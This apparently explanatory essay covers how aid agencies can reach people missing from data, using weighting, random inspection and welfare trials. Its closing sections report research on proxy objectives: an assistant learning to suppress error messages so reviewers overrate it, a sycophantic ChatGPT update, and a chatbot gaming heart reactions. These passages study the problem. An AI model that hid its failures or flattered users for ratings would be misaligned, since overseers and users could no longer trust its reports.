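Sometimes the absence of a signal is itself informative. Rachel Samuels and John Taylor of Georgia Tech studied falls in tweeting during hurricanes, which Taylor describes as an "important secondary predictor" after explicit calls for help. With Neda Mohammadi, they analysed about 1.1 million tweets from nine cities that Hurricanes Harvey, Irma and Nate hit in 2017. They divided the cities into hexagons of 10 square kilometres and measured each one's change in activity:

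deviation = (tweets during the storm − normal average) / normal standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how much the count usually varies. If people in a hexagon normally send 40 tweets, with a standard deviation of 8, and send 12 during the storm, the hexagon's deviation is −3.5. The team then ranked the hexagons in two ways and compared each ranking with federal assessments of building damage. For the first ranking, they treated only surges in tweeting as a sign of trouble. For the second, they treated surges and falls equally. The second ranking correlated more strongly with damage.

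The method can only detect a drop from a normal level of activity. A hexagon that usually sends one tweet, with a standard deviation of 1, can't score below −1 even if the storm destroys every house. One that never sends any has no deviation. The team used six weeks of earlier tweets to establish what was normal, but a longer history wouldn't help where almost nobody tweets. Silence can therefore show that connected people have lost their connection, but it provides no information about people who never had one.

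A district can also go quiet because its residents have evacuated, whether or not the storm damages it. More than 6 million people left home before Irma. Phone location data could help to show whether people have left, if their phones still have power. The results don't cover the gravest case, Puerto Rico, where Hurricane Maria wrecked most of the power and communications networks. The team had meant to include the island but dropped it because so many of the tweets apparently sent from there after the storm had false locations.

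### Making a few people count for many

If a group appears in the data but too rarely, an analyst can give each of its members more weight. Suppose a town has 5,000 homeowners and 5,000 renters, and a damage survey sent through an app draws replies from 900 owners and 100 renters. Of these, 90 owners (10%) and 40 renters (40%) report damage. The raw average is 130 out of 1,000, or 13%. To match the town, each owner should stand for 5.6 people and each renter for 50:

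weighted average = (5,000 × 10% + 5,000 × 40%) / 10,000 = 25%

The correction nearly doubles the estimate. It costs nothing but a reliable count of owners and renters, though censuses tend to miss renters too.

Large weights make an estimate less reliable. The standard error of the renters' damage rate is about 5 percentage points with 100 renters in the sample, but about 22 points with only five. When each of those five represents 1,000 people, one unusual household can change the result for the whole town.

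More seriously, the renters who reply may differ from those who don't. If 40% of renters with the app have damage but 70% of those without it do, giving more weight to the renters with the app still produces an estimate of 40% for all renters. The analyst is assuming that, within each group, the people in the data resemble those missing from it. Grouping people by more characteristics, such as age or income, makes this assumption more plausible but leaves fewer people in each group.

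When nobody from a group appears in the data, the weight would be 5,000 divided by zero. Software may avoid the error by merging the empty group with another one, which assumes that renters suffer as much damage as owners. Without evidence for that assumption, an analyst can only give a range. If the data cover 80% of a town's homes and show damage to 25% of those, the share damaged across the whole town is between 20%, if none of the missing homes are damaged, and 40%, if all of them are. Further replies from the covered 80% won't narrow that range.

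### Inspecting homes chosen by lot

Random inspection needs the fewest assumptions. If an agency picks addresses at random, the chance of a visit doesn't depend on whether anybody called, tweeted or owned a phone. A modest sample can often correct a large, biased source.

Suppose the two storm-hit districts described at the start each have 5,000 homes. District A has 1,000 damaged homes and 200 reports, while District B has 400 damaged homes and 320 reports. The city inspects 200 homes in each district. It can sample from all 5,000 homes, or sample only from those that sent no report and then add the reported homes to the estimate. The table shows the expected results, with approximate 95% margins of error.

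| | District A | District B |
|---|---|---|
| Damaged homes found, drawing from all homes | 40 | 16 |
| Estimated total | 1,000 ± 280 | 400 ± 190 |
| Damaged homes found, drawing from silent homes only | 33 | 3 or 4 |
| Estimated total, with reported homes added | 1,000 ± 250 | 400 ± 85 |

With either design, 400 visits are enough to reverse the misleading ranking from the reports. If the reports are true, the second design is more precise because the city already knows about the reported homes. The gain is largest in District B, where people report most of the damage. The reports are still worth collecting, and the sample shows how reliable they are.

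The city also learns the reporting rates. In District A, it can divide 200 reports by an estimated 1,000 damaged homes to get a rate of 0.2, then use it to interpret reports from the next storm. It would have to update these rates periodically because they can change, as Boston's apparently did after the city redesigned its 311 app.

Franchi and colleagues used a version of this method on their images. The AI model had flagged about 1,850 of them, or about 0.2%, as flooded. One researcher checked 500 randomly chosen flagged images and 500 randomly chosen unflagged ones, and found flooding in 66% of the flagged images and 0.6% of the unflagged ones. Since more than 920,000 images were unflagged, this implies that the model missed about 5,500 images of flooding and correctly flagged about 1,200.

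But 0.6% of 500 is only three images, so the number of missed floods could plausibly be anywhere from about 1,100 to 16,000. The team's estimates of risk across tracts hardly changed when it used 50 checked images instead of 1,000 (the correlation stayed around 0.9). A small sample may therefore be enough to rank places, but a reliable total for a rare problem needs a much larger one. An agency can reduce the sample it needs by drawing more heavily from places where it suspects trouble, as long as it records each address's chance of selection and weights the results accordingly.

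Cost is the usual objection, and Boxer and colleagues raise it for heating. Yet New York already sends inspectors to many residential buildings. Most of those visits follow complaints, so inspectors learn whether the callers were right but almost nothing about buildings where nobody called. Using a small share of visits to inspect buildings chosen at random would start to fill that gap, though it would slow responses to some complaints.

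Random inspection can still miss the people in greatest trouble if they are the least willing to let an official in. It also needs a list to draw from, and a city that uses registered addresses will never select an illegal basement flat or a tent under a bridge.

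## What reaches people who leave no data, and at what cost?

Even after an agency finds people who are missing from the data, they still have to apply, prove who they are and pass whatever test the programme sets before they get help, and some can be lost again at each step. Agencies can make these steps easier, drop some of them or pay everyone, and several large studies have measured the effects.

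### Help with the form

*Take-Up and Targeting* (Finkelstein and Notowidigdo, 2019) reports a trial with about 30,000 Pennsylvanians aged 60 or over who were not receiving food benefits. All were on Medicaid, so they probably qualified. In early 2016 one group got a letter from the state telling them so, with a number to call, and a reminder postcard eight weeks later if they hadn't called. A second group got almost the same letter, but with the number of a non-profit, Benefits Data Trust, whose staff filled in the form with the caller, helped gather documents and submitted the application. A third group got nothing. The table shows the results after nine months.

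| | No letter | Letter | Letter and help by phone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Called the number | n/a | 29% | 30% |
| Applied | 7.7% | 14.7% | 23.8% |
| Enrolled | 5.8% | 10.5% | 17.6% |
| Average monthly benefit of enrollees | $146 | $115 | $101 |
| Cost per extra enrollee | n/a | $20 | $60 |

The letter alone nearly doubled enrolment, and the letter with help tripled it. Similar shares of both groups called, so the difference came from what happened on the phone. Of the callers who got help, 60% went on to apply, compared with 31% of those who didn't. About 90% of the effect remained after 23 months.

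The letters cost about $1 per person and the letters with help about $7. Adding help therefore cost another $6 per person and raised enrolment by a further 7 percentage points, or about $85 for each person whom a letter alone would not have enrolled. (These costs leave out the benefits themselves and the state's work in processing applications.)

The extra enrollees were less needy than people who enrolled without prompting. Food benefits fall as income rises, and enrollees in the group without a letter received $146 a month, while those drawn in by the outreach received about $80, an estimate made by subtracting people who would have enrolled anyway. Those drawn in by the outreach were also healthier and more likely to be White.

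The outreach still reached the poorest, despite the lower average. About 26 of every 1,000 people in the group that got help enrolled and received the maximum benefit for someone living alone, compared with about 12 of every 1,000 in the group without a letter. The help more than doubled the number of these very poor enrollees, even though they became a smaller share of the total. Because this programme enrols everyone who qualifies, the less needy newcomers didn't take places from needier people, as they could have if the number of places were fixed.

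Seventy percent of the people sent letters never called, though most presumably received them, since fewer than 1% of the letters came back undelivered. The non-callers' medical spending in the previous year had been nearly twice that of the callers ($13,656 against $7,316), and their predicted food benefits were slightly higher. These people were still on a state list with a postal address. The trial could not send letters to poor older people who had never signed up for Medicaid, and who probably leave even fainter data trails.

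### What happens when an office closes

Making it harder to apply has had a different effect on who receives help. Staff at the local offices of the US Social Security Administration help people apply for disability benefits, although they don't decide who meets the medical criteria. In *Who Is Screened Out?*, Deshpande and Li (2019) studied 118 office closures by comparing areas that lost their nearest office with areas that lost theirs several years later. After a closure, applications from the surrounding area fell by 10% and the number of new recipients fell by 16%. Both declines lasted at least two years and were largest among people with little education, low earnings and moderately severe conditions.

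Recipients fell by more than applications because the closures mostly put off people who would have qualified. The average postal area lost 3.3 applications and 2.6 awards every three months. On those figures, nearly four in five of the missing applications would have succeeded, while only about half of all applications had succeeded before. (Some of the lost awards may instead belong to people who still applied but, with less help, made a weaker case.)

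Longer drives explained only 4% of the fall in applications. Crowding at neighbouring offices explained 54%, though the average wait there rose by only about five minutes and processing took 3.4 days longer. The rest came from other burdens of switching offices. An agency could therefore lose many of the same applicants by understaffing its offices without closing any.

Deshpande and Li estimate that the closures cost society $5.40 for every dollar they saved, a net loss of $1.2 billion. The estimate assumes that the government's standard of disability is right. If only the most severely disabled people should receive benefits, the closures did more good than harm, so the result depends partly on a judgement about who deserves help.

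### When a hurdle keeps the rich away

Making people apply for aid helped the poor in Indonesia. In *Self-Targeting* (2016), Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues worked with the government on a cash programme that paid about $130 a year for six years and was meant for roughly the poorest 5% of the population. In 200 villages, officials visited households as usual, choosing them from earlier surveys and local leaders' suggestions, and automatically enrolled those that passed a proxy means test. In another 200 villages, chosen at random, anyone who wanted the money had to travel to a registration site, usually within a few kilometres, and queue to take the same test.

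The share of households that applied was 61% at the 5th percentile of consumption, 39% at the middle of the distribution and 10% at the 95th percentile. In the villages with applications, 16% of the poorest twentieth of households received the money, compared with 7% under the usual procedure. Among the richer half, where nobody should have received it, 1% did in the villages with applications and 2.5% did under the usual procedure. Alatas and colleagues estimate that the application process would reduce poverty by 29–41% more than the usual procedure on the same budget, after counting the time people spent applying.

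The programme still missed 84% of the poorest households. Of every 100, about 39 did not apply, and about 45 applied but failed the test or dropped out afterwards. Testing every household without requiring an application would have helped some of the 39 but none of the 45.

Under the usual procedure, officials drew up a list of candidates in advance, while anyone could apply at the registration site. Part of the gain may therefore have come from letting poor people put themselves on the list rather than from deterring the rich. In their 2013 draft, Alatas and colleagues suggested that applications could help very poor people "at the margins of society" make themselves known. But when the team simulated testing every household, the simulated recipients were still less poor on average than those who had applied and passed, so deterring the rich mattered too.

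A household has a reason to apply when

chance of success × value of the aid > cost of applying

Suppose the aid is worth $780 and applying costs $20 in fares and lost wages. A poor family with a 40% chance of passing the test can expect $312, so it applies, while a richer family with a 2% chance can expect about $16, so it stays at home. Even a small cost can deter richer families because they expect to fail the test. Doubling the cost to $40 would not change the richer family's decision, but it might stop a poor family that also has to find someone to look after a sick child. In the trial, placing the registration site farther away reduced the number of applicants without making them any poorer on average.

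A hurdle can screen out the poor rather than the rich when it is harder for the poor to clear. Economists have long argued that queues deter the rich, whose time is worth more in wages. But an extra three kilometres makes little difference to someone who can afford a bus, while it may add 40 minutes each way for someone on foot. Forms are an even greater obstacle for people who read poorly. In the appendix to their paper, Deshpande and Li show that hurdles improve targeting in the standard model, where the burden is time, but worsen it if the burden is instead mental effort that poorer people find harder.

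The formula also helps reconcile the three studies. Almost nobody in the Pennsylvania trial was rich, so a hurdle could deter few ineligible people and mainly affected which poor people enrolled. The Social Security closures took away help with a difficult form, which people with little education needed most. In Indonesia, the whole population could apply, the trip was short, and officials did the testing themselves. A hurdle is most likely to help where many people who don't qualify might otherwise apply, where those people expect to fail, and where the poor can clear it without reading or paying for anything.

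### Fingerprints at the ration shop

Proof of identity is a different kind of hurdle because people who fail it lose the benefit, however poor they are. India's Public Distribution System sells subsidised grain to about 800 million people through licensed dealers, some of whom have stolen it. In Jharkhand, a poor eastern state, the government began requiring cardholders to confirm their identity with a fingerprint linked to Aadhaar, the national identity number.

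Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar (2025), in *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs*, studied the change with a large randomised experiment and a before-and-after comparison of later reforms. They conclude that corruption fell but 1.5–2 million legitimate recipients lost access to benefits at some point during the reforms.

In the rejoinder *Balancing corruption and exclusion*, the economist Jean Drèze and his co-authors dispute how the fall in corruption came about. They point out that the experiment tested only the fingerprint checks, which did not reduce theft but made it harder for people to get their grain. Theft fell after July 2017, when the state began a further reform called reconciliation. The state used the digital sales records to work out how much grain each dealer should still have in stock, and cut the next delivery by that amount.

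Many dealers had already disposed of the grain, so they passed part of the cut on to their customers. In the first month, another 1.6 million people, or 13% of recipients in the areas where the checks had begun early, got nothing. Over four months, households' rations absorbed 49% of the reduction in deliveries. The state then suspended the policy. Muralidharan and colleagues reply that the fingerprint checks made reconciliation possible, and that reconciliation might have worked without the losses if dealers had not been held responsible for grain they no longer had. Drèze calls that speculative, and notes that reconciliation requires complete sales records, which a simpler smart card could also provide.

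Both sides agree that the fingerprint checks alone did harm, and the small number of fake cards helps explain why. At most 3% of ration cards were fake before the change, so in a shop with 1,000 cards, a check that caught every fake would remove at most 30. If it also turned away more than about 3% of genuine cardholders, it would exclude more real families than fake ones. Most of the theft took forms that identity checks could not prevent, such as dealers giving people less than their full ration.

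The harm fell mainly on people with weak links to the official system. The state also cancelled many ration cards with no Aadhaar number attached, calling them fake, although most belonged to real households. These households tended to be poorer, less educated and of lower caste, and nobody told them about the cancellations. Before reconciliation, a dealer might still give grain to a widow whose worn fingerprints the machine couldn't read, because the grain cost him nothing. Once the state deducted unrecorded sales from his deliveries, he had a reason to refuse her.

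According to Drèze, other reforms had already reduced theft in Jharkhand without this trade-off. The state had covered more households, published its records online and made people more aware of what they were owed. A woman who knows that her card entitles her to 20 kilograms can complain when she gets 15, whether or not a scanner recognises her thumbprint.

### Paying everyone, or only the poor

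A government can avoid having to identify the poor by paying everyone, or everyone in a category that is easier to check, such as young children or people over 65. In *Hit and Miss*, Kidd and Athias (2020) used household surveys to measure how well 42 targeted and universal schemes reached their intended recipients. Of 25 programmes or registries that covered less than a quarter of the population, 12 missed more than 70% of intended recipients, and five missed more than 90%. Universal schemes missed fewer than 10%. In *AllotNet*, Nowak (2026) says the smallest share of intended recipients missed in Kidd and Athias's study was 44%, which can only refer to the poverty-targeted schemes.

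Part of this contrast arises because a scheme that pays nearly everyone misses few people. But Hanna and Olken (2018), in *Universal Basic Incomes vs. Targeted Transfers*, argue that a targeted programme can pay each recipient far more on the same budget, so the poor as a group may gain more from it even with many selection errors.

To compare these arguments, suppose a district has 1,000 households, 200 of them poor, and a budget of $100,000. Three hundred households have a child under five, including 90 of the poor ones. A proxy means test costs $4 per household, and 52% of the households it selects are poor, as in the Bangladesh study.

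| | Pay everyone | Pay households with a child under five | Pay 200 households chosen by proxy means test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment per household | $100 | $333 | $480 |
| Poor households paid | 200 | 90 | 104 |
| Poor households that get nothing | 0 | 110 | 96 |
| Total going to the poor | $20,000 | $30,000 | $49,920 |

The test sends two and a half times as much money to the poor as the universal payment does, but it gives nothing to nearly half of them. Which is better for the poor depends on how quickly each extra dollar becomes less useful as a household receives more. If the first $100 does more than about four times as much good per dollar as the next $380, the universal payment is better. That could be true where $100 prevents a family from going hungry, but is less likely where a family needs a larger sum to repair a roof or start a business.

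Advocates of universal schemes reply that the budget isn't fixed. Kidd, in *The Political Economy of ‘Targeting’ of Social Security Schemes*, argues that a scheme's design affects how much political support it gets, and that "programmes for the poor tend to be poor programmes". In this example, a universal scheme would need two and a half times the budget to send the poor as much as targeting does. A rich country can also use income tax to recover payments from people who don't need them, but many poor countries have tax records for only a small part of the population. Nowak reports that official aid from the main donor countries fell by 23.1% in real terms in 2025. This drop makes universal payments harder to afford where governments depend on donors.

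Excluding only the rich is a possible compromise. Brazil's Bolsa Família and South Africa's social grants missed fewer people than most targeted schemes. Development Pathways, the consultancy where Kidd works, attributes the South African result to an attempt to exclude only the affluent, who are fewer. They are probably also easier to identify, since they tend to have bank accounts, property and formal jobs. If a scheme paid everyone for whom it found no evidence of wealth, a faint data trail would help people qualify, but the scheme would also reward people for hiding their assets.

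A universal scheme still has to find people and pay them. It doesn't require evidence that a 70-year-old woman is poor, but it may require proof that she is 70. If she has no birth certificate and the money goes only to bank accounts, she won't receive the pension, even though the law entitles everyone her age to it.

### Offline channels and reserved budgets

An agency that takes applications online can also keep a phone line, a staffed counter and workers who visit people at home. The Pennsylvania trial is strong evidence for the phone line, and the Social Security closures are fairly strong evidence for the counter. The evidence is weaker for home visits, the obvious next step for people who don't answer letters, partly because FEMA stopped its door-to-door canvassing without measuring what difference it made.

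Whom home visits reach also depends on how the homes are chosen. Indonesia's usual procedure sent officials to homes identified from old surveys and local leaders' suggestions, and it reached only 7% of the poorest. A community health worker who visits every household on a street, or a random sample of them, will meet people who are missing from the records and whom local leaders would not have suggested.

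Appeals can correct wrongful exclusions, but an appeal is another signal that some people are much more likely to send than others. Suppose a programme wrongly rejects 100 connected and 100 unconnected households, and half of the connected households appeal but only a tenth of the unconnected ones do. If every appeal succeeds, the programme restores aid to 50 connected households and 10 unconnected ones. It has helped both groups but opened a gap between them. An agency can reduce this gap by telling people in person that it has rejected them, which Jharkhand did not do for the holders of cancelled cards, and by reviewing a random sample of rejections whether or not anyone appeals.

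Some designers of aid software want to rule out automatic rejection. Nowak proposes that a system may queue households for human review but never reject anyone itself. In a newspaper opinion piece, *Should we trust AI with humanitarian aid?*, Kapila (2026) similarly argues that AI can make aid delivery more efficient but can't make moral choices. Human review can catch mistakes, but under a tight budget, households at the end of the queue get nothing, just as if the software had rejected them. Households missing from the data never enter the queue.

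Reserving part of the budget for areas with weak data protects them even when few of their residents apply. Bolsa Família did something similar by giving each municipality a quota of places in the programme, so a well-connected town could not use up the places meant for a remote one, however many applications its residents sent. Development Pathways credits these quotas for much of the programme's relatively good result.

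The right size for a reserve depends on how much the data understate need. In the storm example at the start, splitting 140 repair crews by reports gave District A 54 crews, when its damage warranted 100. If the city reserved 30% of the crews (42) for District A and split the rest by reports, District A would get 80. For District A to get 100, the city would need to reserve 75 crews, more than half of the total. If District A had suffered little damage, a reserve that large would waste crews that District B needed. A city can limit this risk by using the first few crews in each district with few reports to inspect randomly chosen homes, then releasing the rest of the reserve if they find little damage.

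### Can voice and chat tools reach further?

In Pennsylvania, help with applications cost $7 per person rather than $1 because of staff time. AI tools that talk people through a form could reduce that cost and offer help in languages an agency's staff don't speak, but they would not help people who never call.

The two-thirds of people in low-income countries who are offline can't use a chat service that needs the internet unless somebody helps them. A voice service that works on an ordinary phone could reach considerably more people, including those who can't read, especially if the call is free.

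Agencies have begun to use AI widely, but it is less clear how many excluded people it helps them reach. The International Rescue Committee's *How the IRC is using AI to reach more people in crisis* describes its use in 20 projects. As with FEMA's canvassing, a count of projects or conversations can't show how many users would have found help anyway. A trial that introduced a voice line in randomly chosen districts could measure this, as long as its surveys included households without phones.

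### People who don't want to be found

Most of these remedies assume that people want the authorities to know about them, but some have good reasons to stay unknown. An undocumented migrant may fear deportation, a refugee may fear the government she fled, and a woman who has left a violent husband may fear that he will learn her new address. A faint data trail helps protect these people, and an agency that makes them more visible could leave them worse off.

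Data collected to help people can endanger them if it is shared with the wrong party or hacked. Human Rights Watch reported in 2021 that Bangladesh had given personal data about Rohingya refugees to Myanmar, whose army had driven them out. The United Nations refugee agency, which had helped to collect the data, said it had asked the refugees for consent. In January 2022 the International Committee of the Red Cross disclosed that hackers had broken into records on more than 515,000 people, including missing people and families separated by war.

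The risk adds another term to the decision about whether to apply:

chance of success × value of the aid > cost of applying + chance of exposure × harm from exposure

A family with a 40% chance of receiving $780 if it registers has an expected gain of $312. If it believes there is a 1% chance that registering will lead to a deportation, which it would consider as bad as losing $50,000, the expected harm is $500. It will therefore stay away even if applying is free. The expected harm is greatest for the people with the most to lose, and a shorter form or a friendlier phone line will hardly reduce it.

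One way to reach people who leave no data is to collect less of it. A food kitchen doesn't need anyone's name, and a clinic can treat a patient under a number. An agency that must prevent people from collecting aid twice can hand out paper tokens or mark fingers with ink. Collecting less data can mean that more supplies are needed. If a tenth of a kitchen's meals go to people who have already eaten, it needs about 11% more food to feed the same number of people. Staff also lose the ability to follow up, which matters far more for tuberculosis treatment than for a meal.

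Another reply is to separate aid records from law enforcement by keeping them in a different organisation and making it illegal to share them. This allows proper case files and repeat visits, but people have to trust the barrier. A later government can also change the law, so records kept for ten years have to stay safe under every government in that time. An agency can't hand over data it never collected or has already deleted, so a legal barrier works best when the agency also keeps as little data as possible.

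An agency can also help without registering anyone, by choosing places instead of people. It can repair the water supply for a whole settlement, vaccinate everyone who comes to a mobile clinic, or leave food with a church that migrants trust. It can't easily make large payments to individuals this way, and it will help some people who are not in need. But where most residents are poor, those inclusion errors may be a smaller problem than a registration drive that frightens away the people it is meant to help.

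None of these replies prevents an agency from estimating how much help a place needs, because planning requires totals rather than names. Workers can count occupied shelters or run an anonymous survey. They have to be careful with small areas, though. A published map showing 40 undocumented families on one block identifies nobody by name, but the immigration police could still use it to find them.

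## What does this imply for setting an AI system's objective through observable proxies?

People decide on reserved budgets, home visits and random inspections outside the computer system. When software divides the budget, its designers must also choose what it should maximise, usually something in the records.

Suppose an agency has 100 units of aid for two groups of equal size. Each group's benefit is the square root of what it receives, so the first units do the most good. If the groups receive x₁ and x₂, true welfare is

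√x₁ + √x₂

which is highest when each group gets 50. But the agency's records capture only a quarter of group 2's benefit, perhaps because few of its members answer follow-up surveys. The software therefore maximises

√x₁ + ¼√x₂

The recorded total is at its maximum when moving a little aid from one group to the other no longer raises it. This happens when 1/√x₁ equals ¼/√x₂, which means x₁ is 16 times x₂.

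| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Recorded total | True welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even split | 50 | 50 | 8.84 | 14.14 |
| Split in proportion to recording rates | 80 | 20 | 10.06 | 13.42 |
| Highest recorded total | 94 | 6 | 10.31 | 12.13 |

The software's choice raises the recorded total by 17% compared with an even split, but lowers true welfare by 14%. A manager tracking recorded benefit would see steady improvement.

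The middle row resembles the case of the city that split its repair crews by reports. Maximising does more damage because, with square-root benefits, it allocates aid in proportion to the square of the recording rate. A group recorded at a quarter of the other's rate therefore gets a sixteenth as much aid. The size of the effect depends on how quickly the benefits of additional aid diminish. If benefits followed a logarithm, which flattens faster, the software would split the aid 80 to 20. If every unit of aid did equal good, group 2 would get nothing.

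The records can also look trustworthy for a while. If the agency had started with 10 units for group 1 and 90 for group 2, recorded and true welfare would both have risen until the split was even. After that, the recorded total would have kept rising while true welfare fell from 14.14 to 12.13, below its starting value of 12.65. If the agency had ended a pilot at the even split, it would have seen only the period when both measures rose.

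### What happens to whatever the objective omits

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove a more general result. In their model, a person cares about L features of the world and always prefers more of each. A robot changes the world to maximise an objective that includes only J of those features (J < L). All the features draw on shared resources, so once these are fully used, more of one feature means less of another. Each feature also has a floor below which it can't fall.

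Their first theorem is that if the robot's changes settle down, every feature missing from the objective ends up at its lowest possible value. If an omitted feature were still above that value, the robot could score higher by lowering it slightly and putting the freed resources into a feature the objective includes, so its changes would not have settled.

Their second theorem shows that, for any level of welfare, however low, the robot eventually pushes the world below it if two conditions hold. The floor of an omitted feature must be low enough, and, roughly, moving far enough in any direction must make the world either impossible or undesirable. Diminishing returns usually satisfy the second condition. That condition is also necessary, since without it some incomplete objectives would not lead to disaster.

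Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but put only two of these in the objective. Total welfare rises, levels off and then falls, whichever two they choose.

A fixed aid budget is a shared resource of this kind, and each group's welfare can serve as a feature. If the records captured none of group 2's benefit, the software would give all 100 units to group 1. True welfare would be 10, or 29% below its best value. It could not fall further, because group 2's welfare with no aid is the square root of zero, which is zero. The unlimited harm described in the second theorem therefore does not arise here. That theorem becomes more relevant when people depend on the aid to survive.

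Several of the model's assumptions fit aid less well. An agency can usually withhold only its own help, which limits the harm, though it can also close a clinic that people rely on. Helping one group also doesn't always leave less for another. A repaired water main improves the supply both for households in the records and for those outside them. Agencies revise their objectives, whereas the theorems assume that the robot pursues the same one forever. The paper leaves the pooling of several people's preferences to later work, so treating groups as features is an extension of it.

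One remedy in the paper is to hold every omitted feature constant, so that any gain in the objective is a real gain. For an agency, this would mean guaranteeing that no group's support falls below its present level, which would have prevented the move from 50 and 50 to 94 and 6. But it would also preserve a split of 94 and 6 if the agency started there, and it requires the designers to know which features they have omitted.

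The other remedy is to revise the objective regularly. At each step, the person includes the features where extra resources would currently do the most good, lets the robot work for a while, and chooses again. This helps if the robot doesn't waste resources and changes the world slowly enough for the person to keep up. Combining the two remedies can reach the best possible state. In the two-group example, when the split is 94 to 6, an extra unit does four times as much good in group 2 as in group 1, so an agency that knew this would redirect aid until the split was even. But the recording gap hides this from the agency, so regular revision helps only if the agency gets information from outside its usual records.

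### Does the measure capture the concept?

Social scientists have long had tests for this problem. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) brings them to computer science. It distinguishes a *construct*, an idea such as need that nobody can observe directly, from its *operationalisation*, the formula that stands in for it. Developers usually check how well a model predicts new data of the same kind, but they can use these tests to check whether the data are about the right thing. The table applies the tests to the storm example, in which reports stand in for damage.

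| Test | Question | Reports as a measure of damage |
|---|---|---|
| Test–retest reliability | Do repeated measurements agree if nothing has changed? | Yes: District A sends about 38% of reports after every storm |
| Face validity | Do the results look plausible? | Yes, to anyone who hasn't seen the streets |
| Content validity | Does the measure include everything relevant and nothing else? | No: it mixes damage with willingness to report |
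| Convergent validity | Does it agree with trusted measures of the same thing? | No, if the comparison is with inspections |
| Discriminant validity | Does it track things it shouldn't? | Probably, such as phone ownership |
| Predictive validity | Does it predict related facts outside the measure? | No: District A would have more repair bills but sends fewer reports |
| Hypothesis validity | Does it support well-founded ideas about the construct? | Doubtful, if flimsier houses belong to people who report less |
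| Consequences | What happens when people use it? | District A gets 38% of the crews instead of 71% |

Reports pass the tests that are easiest to run. They are reliable and plausible, and would probably agree with a count of tweets if the same people send both. Jacobs and Wallach warn that agreement between two measures with the same flaw gives a false sense of security. More demanding tests need an independent measurement, and even these can establish validity only to a degree.

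Simple checks can still catch serious errors. The British benefit Universal Credit measured income over a rolling month that began when a person claimed. A claimant paid £1,000 on 30 March and £1,000 on 29 April could appear to earn £2,000 a month and lose benefit. The benefit's developers could have found this error by calculating the same person's income from several starting dates.

### Feedback from people who see only part of what happened

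Developers can avoid writing a formula for the objective by using people's judgements of results as the proxy. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of a model's outputs. A second model, the *reward model*, learns to predict which output they will prefer, and the developers train the first model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly.

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies what happens when the judges see only part of the result. In one example, an AI assistant installs software and a person judges it by reading a log. The assistant can add a command that suppresses error messages. A reader who finds no error may think the assistant never attempted the step, when it actually tried and failed. If readers rarely suspect this, training rewards the assistant for hiding errors.

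The paper calls this *deceptive inflation*, where a system scores better by making people overestimate it more. Its opposite is *overjustification*, where a system gives up real value to make its good work visible, for example by filling the log with detail the reader doesn't want. A system can do either without intending anything. Lang and colleagues prove that if what people see is fully determined by what happened, and training produces a system that is not truly the best, that system must show at least one of these faults.

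A relief system could develop the same fault. Suppose its judges see only each district's list of open cases. They would give 10 points to a district where everyone has received help, −10 to one the agency has abandoned, and 2 to one with a visible backlog. If they think a district with an empty list has a 20% chance of being abandoned, they give it 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 6 points. Sending outreach workers would turn the empty list into a backlog and lower the score to 2. Training would therefore discourage outreach unless the judges put the chance of abandonment above 40%.

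Accounting for what the judges can see helps, but may not be enough. Some different goals would produce identical feedback, so no method could tell them apart, even with unlimited feedback and perfect knowledge of the judges' beliefs. In four small simulations, ordinary training never found the best behaviour, while training that modelled the judges' limited view found it in three. The team attributes one of those successes to luck.

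### Thumbs and hearts

Training a chatbot on users' reactions can contribute to flattery. In late April 2025, OpenAI released a ChatGPT update that flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update's changes, which included a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check.

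The new version did well in the usual checks, and users in a small trial liked it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but the company launched it because of the users' response and began withdrawing it three days later. It has since promised to block launches over such concerns even when the metrics are favourable. In its first statement, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". The company's own early assessment does not separate the effect of the ratings from the effects of the other changes.

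Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, report a more controlled experiment with Meta's chatbot. Users can press and hold a message to add a heart, and about 0.1% of messages get one. The team trained a model to predict hearts, then trained versions of the chatbot to earn them alongside separate scores for helpfulness and safety. In a live trial, the version with the most weight on hearts received 28% more of them than the baseline, but its helpfulness score was 16% lower. Because people often leave a heart when they end a conversation, this version also learned to say goodbye. The share of its messages containing "bye" rose from 0.7% to 2.8%, and it sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to people who had not finished.

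The 28% increase raised the number of hearts from 1,000 per million messages to about 1,280. Nobody knows what users thought of the other 998,720 messages. The training data still labelled every message without a heart as 0, so someone who got a useful answer and left counted the same as someone who got a useless one or didn't know that hearts existed. The predictor's scores had a correlation of 0.95 with changes in the rate of hearts across ten earlier versions, which is excellent by ordinary standards. That correlation only measures accuracy about hearts, which were most common in conversations about companionship, recommendations and personal writing.

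### Who is missing from the feedback?

Many people do not use these systems. An early 2025 Pew Research Center survey found that 34% of American adults, and 58% of those under 30, had ever used ChatGPT, while 20% of adults had heard nothing about it. Use has spread since then, and OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* reports that by May 2025 adoption was growing more than four times as fast in the lowest-income countries as in the highest-income ones. But fast growth can start from a very low level, and it doesn't show who leaves ratings.

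Much less is known about who gives the feedback. Researchers often rely on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, but its users are anonymous, and *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) notes that heavy users dominate it. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025), which trains models on such conversations, found that some users gave little feedback while others showed clear and consistent preferences. According to a summary in *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (2026), Cooper and Zafiroglu's survey of early ChatGPT users in *Constraining Participation* (2024) suggests that the design of ChatGPT's feedback buttons encourages short, frequent comments on performance and discourages discussion among users.

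Silence from chatbot users can reflect satisfaction rather than unmet need. Suppose a chatbot satisfies 800 of its 1,000 users, and 1% of satisfied users leave a rating compared with 10% of dissatisfied ones. The company receives 8 positive ratings and 20 negative ones, so the chatbot appears to satisfy 29% of its users instead of 80%, even though most of those who left no rating were satisfied. As with the storm reports, an analyst could correct the figure only by learning the response rates from another source.

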